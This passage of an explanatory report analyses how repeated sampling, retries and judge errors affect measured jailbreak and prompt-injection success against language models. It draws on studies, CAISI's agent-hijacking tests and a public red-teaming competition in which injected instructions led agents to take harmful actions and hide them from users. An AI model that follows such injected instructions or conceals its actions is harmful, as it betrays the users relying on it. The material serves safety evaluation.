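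| Harmful content, no clear refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were responses without a clear refusal. The broadest definition counts both the same as harmful instructions. That may suit a company that wants every response to be usable, but the first row is the most relevant for estimating what an attacker could obtain.

Broadwater's central claim is that repeated sampling changes how the models compare. In the ordinary test, GPT-OSS and Gemma had almost equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the stress test, Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the broadest definition of failure. However, GPT-OSS did better than Gemma in both tests.

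The extra runs cannot explain the wider gap either. If p is constant, the average over three runs has the same expected value as the average over 100, but is less precise. The difference in scoring rules does not account for the gap. A response without a clear refusal earns half a point in the score and counts as a whole failure in the stress test, but applying the scoring rule to the labels from the 100 runs would still give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92, well below the published scores. Something else must have differed between the two calculations.

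Broadwater (2026) reports the failure rates from the ordinary test in a companion paper on the same experiment, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. Three models failed on roughly 7% to 11% of runs and the fourth on 31.9%. Three runs per prompt were therefore enough to separate the weakest model from the others. Broadwater writes that some models changed rank under repeated sampling, but does not publish the rankings.

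The stress test does support the narrower conclusion that, for every model, fewer prompts remained free of failures after many runs than after three. This has to happen if some prompts fail only occasionally, and it means that a record without failures does not prove a prompt is safe. Broadwater estimates that testing 225 prompts on one model costs $0.06 with three runs per prompt and only $0.95 with fifty.

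One researcher found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. This holds for averages over many prompts, but a single prompt that rarely fails can need far more runs.

Neither Larsen nor Broadwater tested a frontier model from 2026, so their results do not show how consistently the newest models refuse harmful requests. Larsen tested only small, open models and does not settle whether larger ones behave the same way. Broadwater's only closed model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, still varied between runs in the Princeton experiments, but those experiments measured whether agents completed ordinary tasks.

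### Whether models should answer deterministically

If inconsistency is a weakness, one remedy is to remove the variation by using temperature zero and batch-invariant code. Larsen found the lowest flip rates at temperature zero and recommends lower temperatures where safety is critical. Full determinism would also prevent an attacker from gaining anything by resending an identical prompt.

Determinism also makes faults easier to trace. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic runs for checking whether a new version of a system behaves differently and for reconstructing incidents. If only the version has changed and the output differs, the developer knows that the new version is responsible. Hydari and Iqbal do not conclude that deployed systems should always be deterministic.

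In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) oppose making determinism the default aim. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible responses, so a tester who sees one fixed response per prompt learns little about the others. They claim that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare, dangerous responses, and that determinism makes any successful attack work every time.

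A deterministic test can misstate how often a model complies. For example, a model might begin its response with "Sure" 40% of the time and then comply, and begin with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" 30% of the time each and then refuse. Sampled at temperature 1, it refuses 60% of the time. At temperature zero, it always begins with the most likely word, "Sure", and always complies. If "Sure" instead had a probability of 20% and the other two about 40% each, with "Sorry" slightly ahead, the model would always refuse at temperature zero, and repeating the test would never reveal that it complies 20% of the time at temperature 1.

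A fixed seed can also turn occasional failures into permanent ones. Suppose the quiz model has a p of 0.02 on each of 1,000 questions, and the company gives every question its own fixed seed. The model would then reveal the answers to about 20 questions every time and never reveal the rest, though the average failure rate would still be 2%. A player who reworded one of the safe questions would change the probabilities and might get the answer.

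The experimental evidence partly supports Joshi and colleagues. In Larsen's study, 5.1% of prompts flipped on Llama at temperature 0 and 23.6% at 1.0, so tests at 0 would miss much of the variation that users see at higher temperatures. But deterministic tests do not always make a model look safer. In Broadwater's main experiment, the failure rates of three models hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to 3%. Always choosing the most likely token can make text repetitive, so gibberish may explain GPT-OSS's higher rate at 0, though Broadwater does not say so.

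A company should test a model with the same settings it uses in deployment. If customers will use the model at temperature 0.7, the tester should sample repeatedly at 0.7, because a test at zero measures a different system. If the deployed system really is deterministic, one run shows what every user who sends that exact prompt will get. More repetitions would not reveal the remaining risk, which comes from changes to the prompt.

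Joshi and colleagues propose a less strict goal than identical output, which they call distributional reproducibility. Individual responses may differ, but the frequency of each kind of response should stay the same across seeds, machines and batches. A company could then measure a failure rate on its own computers and expect the same rate in use. Consistent with this goal, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with its margin of error, or using FP32 if there is only time for one run at temperature zero. In their tests, averaging reduced the differences between machine set-ups. On AIME, the reasoning model's score had varied by 9.15 points at temperature zero, but it varied by 1.7 points when averaged over 16 sampled runs and by 0.4 points when averaged over 64.

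## How retries turn inconsistency into successful attacks

Resending a prompt helps an attacker only if the model sometimes changes its decision. How much it helps depends on the average failure probability and on how failure probability varies across prompts.

### Two models with the same average

Retries can affect models with the same average failure rate very differently. All three models in the table fail on 2% of single attempts over 100 prompts. After 50 attempts at each prompt, the model with a p of 0.02 on every prompt has failed at least once on about 64% of the prompts. The model that always fails on two prompts and never on the other 98 has still failed on only 2%.

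| Failure probabilities | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 on all 100 prompts | 2% | 18% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 on 10 prompts, 0 on 90 | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 on 2 prompts, 0 on 98 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average chance of success per attempt, the success rate after several attempts is highest when every prompt has the same chance, p. Variation in p between prompts lowers it because repeat successes on the same prompt do not add to the share of goals achieved.

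The model that always fails on two prompts is also easier to repair, because the same two prompts fail in every run and the company knows what to fix. When p is 0.02 for every prompt, different prompts fail each time, and blocking the ones that failed in one run would barely change the result of the next.

### Estimating the success rate at k attempts

A tester who has run a prompt n times and recorded c successful attacks can estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

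1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose 2 of 10 runs succeeded and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 56 of them include neither success. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The average of these estimates over all prompts is the ASR at k attempts.

The counting formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where a success is a working program. That paper found that the simpler method of putting the measured rate, c/n, into 1 − (1 − p)^k consistently gives too low a figure. For example, if p is 0.02, the true chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 18%. A tester with only ten runs will usually see no success and estimate zero. Averaged over all possible results of those ten runs, the simpler method gives 12%, while the counting formula gives the correct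 18%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires independent runs and that n should be reasonably large compared with k. At a minimum, n must be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that with fewer than k runs, no estimator is right on average for every value of p. This is because the average of anything calculated from n runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. A tester with 100 runs per prompt who wants to estimate the result of 1,000 attempts therefore has to assume something about how p varies between prompts.

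Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge's false alarms accumulate over attempts in the same way as real failures. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as violations, a model that never breaks its policy will appear to fail on about 60% of prompts after 90 attempts at each.

### Why the average can follow a power law

In 2024 researchers reported that, as attackers make more attempts, the share of harmful prompts that have not yet produced a violation often falls roughly as a power law. In other words, after N attempts this unbroken share is proportional to N^(−a) for some constant a. If a is 0.5, making 100 times as many attempts reduces the unbroken share to a tenth. (Strictly, the law describes the negative logarithm of the ASR, which is almost equal to the unbroken share once most prompts have broken.)

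Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this is surprising. If each attempt on a single prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. This shrinks exponentially as N grows, which is eventually much faster than any power law. They confirmed that individual prompts behave this way, so the power law must come from averaging over prompts with different values of p.

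After N attempts, nearly all prompts whose chance p of success per attempt is well above 1/N have broken, and nearly all those with p well below 1/N have not. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of prompts with p below 1/N. If the share of prompts with p below any small value x is proportional to x^a, then setting x = 1/N makes the unbroken share proportional to N^(−a).

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The average of (1 − p)^N is then 1/(N + 1), so about 9% of prompts are unbroken after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. If every prompt had a p of 0.5, the same average, only 0.1% would be unbroken after 10 attempts and about one in a million after 20. The decline is slower in the first case because a few prompts have a very small p.

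Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears if and only if the distribution of p has this shape near zero. In data on 159 harmful prompts, they found a power law for several large commercial models but not for Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose unbroken share fell faster than any power law. Attacks on it succeeded for every prompt within the attempts allowed, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline.

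### A formula based on the Beta distribution

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across prompts. This distribution covers values between 0 and 1, and two parameters, a and b, set its shape. The density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), and the average is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density is highest close to zero.

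Under this assumption, the average of (1 − p)^N is exactly

[Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers; Γ(4), for example, is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. When N is large, the second fraction is close to N^(−a), so

ASR at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] N^(−a).

The exponent a also describes how many prompts have a very small p. Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average p is 0.4/4.4, or 9%, and Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69. After 100 attempts, the formula gives an unbroken share of 1.69 × 100^(−0.4) = 0.27 and an ASR of 73%, close to the exact 74%. The table compares the exact values with those for a model whose p equals the average p above on every prompt.

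| Attempts per prompt | Beta distribution, a = 0.4, b = 4 | Same p on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |

From 100 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase breaks about 60% of the prompts that were still unbroken.

### How well the formula forecasts

To make a forecast, a tester runs each prompt n times, estimates a and b from the numbers of successes, and measures the ASR at n directly. The tester then follows Feng and colleagues and multiplies the unbroken share at n by (n/N)^a to forecast the unbroken share after N attempts. If 26% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 0.26 × 0.1^0.4, or about 10% unbroken.

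They tested this on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they ran every request 10,000 times to establish the true ASR at 1,000 attempts, then forecast it from 100 of the runs. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Putting each prompt's measured rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N gave an average error of 12.04 points.

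The comparison makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The simpler method treats any prompt with no success in 100 runs as unbreakable, so it was bound to do badly. In five of the twelve combinations, the true ASR was also above 98%, which left little room for a forecast to be too low. Over the other seven, the average error was about 2.3 points. In the worst case, the true figure was 88.6% and the forecast was 82.5%. That is still accurate enough to be useful, and forecasting takes far less computation than running every prompt 1,000 times.

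Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous for a defender than overestimating. The Beta distribution also did not always fit. It passed the researchers' statistical check for nine combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two, partly because too many prompts had a p close to 0 or 1.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had a more serious version of this problem. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some prompts, but rarely or never in 100 attempts for many others. A Beta distribution could not reproduce even the measured results, so the paper draws no conclusion about more than 100 attempts.

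The ranking of attacks by success rate can also change as the number of attempts grows. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. This makes it hard to compare published rates that are based on different numbers of attempts, a problem that *Fair ASR* (2026) identifies as common.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

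Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack replaces the power law with exponential decay. In their argument, the form of the decay depends on the most resistant prompts. The share of prompts still unbroken follows a power law if some prompts have a p arbitrarily close to zero, but it eventually decays exponentially if the attack raises p to at least some minimum on every prompt. With a minimum of 0.1, at most about 0.003% of prompts (0.9^100) can remain unbroken after 100 attempts.

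Their experiments fit this account. Small and medium-sized open models under stronger attacks showed a faster, roughly exponential decline, while an OpenAI model stayed close to a power law. But they measured unbroken shares only down to about 0.1%, and they describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both shapes. He made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful prompts on small open models and found that the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after hundreds. He attributes the later exponential decline to the limited number of prompts in the test. An average over 400 prompts is a sum of 400 exponentials, and once attacks have succeeded on all but the most resistant prompt, only that prompt's exponential remains.

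If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over an unlimited supply of prompts, the expected share still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is 0.1%. With only 100 prompts, at p values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995, the expected unbroken share after 100 attempts is almost the same as for the unlimited supply, at just under 1%. After 1,000 attempts it is about 0.007%, roughly fifteen times lower than for the unlimited supply, because the set contains no prompt with a p below 0.005.

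A real minimum and a small test set can therefore produce the same curve. A tester can tell them apart by adding prompts. The exponential decline will begin at the same point if the minimum is real, but later if the minimum comes from the size of the set. In Biroli's data, the decline began later as he included more prompts. This supports his explanation for the models and attacks he tested, but does not rule out a real minimum when a strong attack is used against a weak model.

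Biroli's model assumes that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. This makes extremely small values of p rarer than under a Beta distribution, and the exponent keeps rising. He fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 variations of each prompt, then forecast the share of prompts that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. His model's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta distribution's were wrong by about 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on the other.

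The evidence has weaknesses. When people checked a sample of one model's responses, they agreed with only 14% of the violations that Biroli's main judge had reported. His forecasts were still better when he repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose reports people agreed with 79% of the time. He tested forecasts to 10,000 attempts on only two models, both from the Qwen family, and no independent group has repeated that test.

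How far a forecast extrapolates matters more than which curve it uses. On one of Biroli's models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and Feng and colleagues' results support forecasts of up to ten times the number of attempts measured. Beyond that, the forecast depends largely on the choice of distribution. If the exponent rises or the decline becomes exponential, a fixed power law underestimates the attacker's success, which may be why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

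Truly unbreakable prompts would cause the opposite error, because a Beta distribution implies that every prompt eventually breaks. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a share of prompts have a p of exactly zero, so the ASR levels off below 100%. But a prompt with a p of 0.0001 has a 99% chance of producing no violation in 100 attempts, so a tester can hardly distinguish it from an unbreakable one. Over 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of breaking.

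### The CAISI hijacking tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how retries affect indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results therefore do not show how current models would perform.

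CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings built at ETH Zurich that includes an office, a travel service, a messaging platform and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

The test of retries used five such tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. With one attempt at each attack, the average success rate was 57%. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%.

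If every attack had had a 57% chance of success, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. But 20% never succeeded, which shows that p varied widely. An attack with a p of 0.1 would have only a 7% chance of failing 25 times in a row, so most of the attacks that never succeeded probably had a p well below 0.1. Results also differed widely between tasks, and CAISI recommends reporting them separately because some tasks do far more damage than others.

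In a different experiment, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for this model. They designed the attacks using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those.

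Retrying an attack gives the attacker more attempts without changing p, while adapting the attack raises p. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so the increases of 23 and 70 points do not show which method is generally more effective. They do show that a low success rate for existing attacks is little evidence that attacks written for the model will also fail, and repeating the existing attacks would not reveal this.

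### A public competition in prompt injection

In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan and its partners published the results of a much larger test in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent perform a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply to the user.

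Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success rate (ASR) usually means the share of goals achieved, not the share of successful attempts. By that measure, participants succeeded on 13 of 37 goals (35%) against Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also show that its failures were spread unevenly across goals. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or roughly 324 per goal if divided equally. If each of those attempts had had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have achieved about 80% of the goals instead of 35%. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, though participants could also choose where to focus.

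Participants were mostly searching for better prompts, and the researchers removed exact duplicates before counting. When the researchers later reran a sample of the successful attacks, at least half of those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again. The 0.5% is an average over many attacks that almost never work and a few that often do. An attacker who has found one that often works may need only two or three attempts.

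Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of effective attacks. Participants could succeed at the same goal repeatedly, so the number of different goals achieved may not have grown steadily.

The attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Because these conditions favoured them, the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks in which the attacker cannot respond to the agent. When the researchers tested the successful attacks they had collected on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the sharp differences between models, which capability alone did not explain. For a company choosing a model, those differences are more informative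 than the fact that all 13 failed at least once.

### When retries are cheap

CAISI says that retries help attackers who can make them "without incurring significant costs". *TRACE* (2026) measures an attacker's effort as the average number of attempts per goal divided by the ASR. An attacker who makes 20 attempts per goal and achieves 40% of the goals makes 50 attempts per success. These attempts can cost almost nothing for someone using a model through an ordinary account. Broadwater estimated the cost of more than 11,000 test runs at less than a dollar.

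Retries are easiest when the attacker can see each response, send the next attempt at once and face no penalty for failing. Most jailbreaks meet these conditions because the attacker is the user. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, no provider can observe or limit their attempts.

A limit on attempts works best when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is already low. An attacker restricted to ten attempts has a 1% chance of success if p is 0.001 and a 97% chance if p is 0.3. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found this pattern in experiments, where capping attempts protected stronger models considerably and weaker ones very little.

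Account bans limit attempts in a less predictable way. Suppose that after each unsuccessful attempt the provider has a probability d of detecting the attacker and closing the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02 and there is no monitoring, an attacker who keeps retrying will eventually succeed. If the provider detects 5% of failed attempts and bans the account when it does, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban falls to 29%. If it detects half of them, the chance falls to 4%. But an attacker with five accounts would still have an 82% chance at the 5% detection rate, unless the provider recognises that the accounts belong together. Bans are therefore most useful where new accounts are expensive or require proof of identity.

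Attackers can also avoid bans by practising on a different model. In the competition, this would have been poor preparation for attacking Claude Opus 4.5, since none of the sampled attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on it. But the attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

Some attacks allow only one attempt. An agent may read an invoice once, pay it or refuse, and never open it again. The attacker may not learn whether the attack worked. For that invoice, the relevant figure is the success rate of a single attempt, and an ASR at 25 attempts would exaggerate the danger.

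This protects a single targeted company better than it protects companies as a group. An attacker who does not care which company pays can send the invoice to 10,000 companies. Each company's agent decides only once, but at a success rate of 0.5% the attacker would still expect about 50 payments.

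## How much of the measured variation comes from the test itself

Testers estimate a model's failure probability from a judge's labels on a limited number of responses, so results can differ between tests even when the model's behaviour has not changed. Suppose the quiz model refuses every time, but the judge randomly mislabels 5% of refusals as violations. Over five runs, those errors alone would make about 23% of prompts appear to flip.

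### How judge errors change a measured rate

Let a be the true success rate of an attack, the share of responses that break the policy. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of violations that it labels as violations. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels as violations.

A response can receive the label "violation" in two ways. It may be a violation, with probability a, that the judge recognises, or a harmless response, with probability 1 − a, that the judge wrongly flags. Adding the two gives the expected measured rate:

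TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

For example, if 100 of 1,000 responses break the policy, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 flags 90 violations and 45 harmless responses. The measured rate is 13.5%, although the true rate is 10%.

False positives distort the measured violation rate most when violations are rare. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.02, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has an expected measured rate of 2.1%, and a model that fails 1% of the time has an expected measured rate of 2.9%. The tenfold difference in true rates shrinks to a factor of about 1.4.

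Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In their example, attacks on both systems truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following results for 1,000 responses from each system:

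| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual violations | 500 | 500 |
| Violations that the judge recognises | 380 (TPR 0.76) | 450 (TPR 0.90) |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 80 (FPR 0.16) | 150 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct labels | 800 | 800 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but on A it mostly misses violations and on B it mostly raises false alarms.

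Real judges show similar differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reversed the order of the two models.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human labelers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's safe, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The automated judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more. The automated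 figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues estimated them by counting pixels in a chart. Their calculation also treats the two sets of responses as unrelated, although both models answered the same prompts, and a paired comparison might have detected a smaller difference.

### Correcting for the judge

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

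This gives the correct answer for both systems in the table, since (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 both equal 0.5. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The tester estimates the TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a sample of responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a margin of error for the corrected rate and a way to choose the human-labelled sample that makes this margin smaller.

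*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, that is, when TPR − FPR is small. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR 0.45, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. Reusing the judge's error rates from one model on another assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both. Applying system A's error rates to system B would give a corrected rate of 73%, further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 60%.

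For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On average, the four automated judges they tested did only slightly better than a coin flip. The judges' accuracy also depended on the attack, the model and the subject of the request. Attacks that generate many responses benefited most from the judges' false positives, which accumulate over attempts.

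However, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge should label correctly, so the result measures a judge's accuracy on difficult cases rather than over a whole test. The human labellers also counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if the information was wrong. A judge that requires useful information would disagree with them without necessarily making a mistake.

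### When the judge's verdict varies

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied judges that can label the same response differently each time. They counted an attack as successful only if all k of the judge's verdicts were "harmful". They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges.

When k increased from 1 to 10, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. The rate for one attack fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature zero, the rates did not fall.

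This shows that the judge caused the fall, because making the judge deterministic would not have removed a fall caused by inconsistency in the models under attack. The paper gives an example in which seven of ten responses are clearly harmful and the judge flags each of the three borderline responses half the time. One verdict per response gives an average success rate of 85%. Requiring ten harmful verdicts per response gives about 70%, because a borderline response has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being flagged ten times in a row.

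The lower figure is not necessarily closer to the truth. If a judge labels a violation as harmful 95% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is only 60%. Requiring unanimous verdicts therefore removes some random false alarms but also misses violations. It does not correct systematic errors, because a judge that consistently mislabels a harmless response will do so all ten times.

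The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's results section describes a set of 10 prompts, while the margins of error in an appendix are based on 1,000. With 10 prompts, one changed result moves a rate by 10 points within a single run of the attack. The results also show success rates falling at higher judge temperatures, as one would expect when every verdict must agree, which contradicts the introduction's claim that a higher temperature inflates them. The finding that success rates don't fall at temperature zero is more convincing than any of the exact figures, because a deterministic judge must give the same verdict every time.

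Larsen's judge had the same problem. A tester can separate the two sources of variation by saving every response and sending each one to the judge several times. Disagreement between verdicts on the same saved response comes from the judge. To measure the model's own consistency, the tester compares different responses to the same prompt, using a judge whose verdicts are stable. Setting a hosted judge's temperature to zero may not make its verdicts stable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

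The choice of judge can affect a score far more than variation between the same judge's repeated verdicts. In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three judges labeled 141 responses from a safety benchmark, using several wordings of their instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%, partly because random errors largely cancel when many calls are averaged.

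They do not cancel when a rule requires every verdict to agree, or when one harmful verdict in many attempts is enough to count the attack as successful, as in ASR at k attempts.

Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error, a measure of the typical error in the average, by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and calling each judge eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. But averaging over judges cannot correct a mistake they all make, so some human labels are still necessary.

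### Comparing the same quantity

Comparing two ASRs can be unfair even if the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each ASR must accurately measure its own probability (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would break the first condition, however many patients took part. The researchers recommend making the underlying probability explicit with a threat model that states what counts as success, which harmful goals the test represents, and what the attacker can do.

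One of their examples is a 2023 comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from that year. The method from Huang's team, which varied the model's sampling settings, had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for characters to add to a prompt. But the team gave GCG one response per prompt, from the final version of each attack. For its own method, it collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and used the one that a scoring program rated most harmful.

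The 89% is therefore close to an ASR over 392 attempts, while the 31% is an ASR for a single attempt. A prompt with only a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the different versions of the prompt it produced during its search.

A repeat of the experiment tested whether the sampling settings themselves mattered, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

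The two results are compatible because temperature changed how the chances of success were spread across prompts. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. The average barely changed, but retries succeed more often when the same average is spread over more prompts, as with the models that all failed on 2% of single attempts.

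The result was less clear on the smaller 7B chat model, whose success rate for a single response rose noticeably with temperature. Both models date from 2023, so neither result shows how temperature affects current models. But the effect of spreading success over more prompts does not depend on a model's age, so a tester should report the success rates for both one response and many.

Retries can also make a sophisticated attack look more effective than it is. Chu, Liu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, allowing about 50 attempts per prompt, and the best had a success rate of 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached 83%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They recommend that anyone proposing a new jailbreak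 show that it beats resending the original prompt the same number of times.

Some of those 160 prompts were also not clearly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts in the "political activities" category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Some prompts therefore do not test the policy, and correcting for judge errors does not fix that.

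Chouldechova and colleagues chose their examples from well-known papers and did not count how many published comparisons have these faults, so the examples show that the faults are serious where they occur, but not how common they are.

### How precise a measured rate is

If n independent runs produce a failure rate of p, the standard error of that rate is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a large sample, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate is a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

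With 75 failures in 150 runs, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues use the more exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives a range of 41.7% to 58.3%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

The simple formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If a test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against approximations based on the central limit theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points, and compares alternatives, including the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals.

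For a test with no failures, a short calculation gives an upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean runs, to 0.05 gives the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

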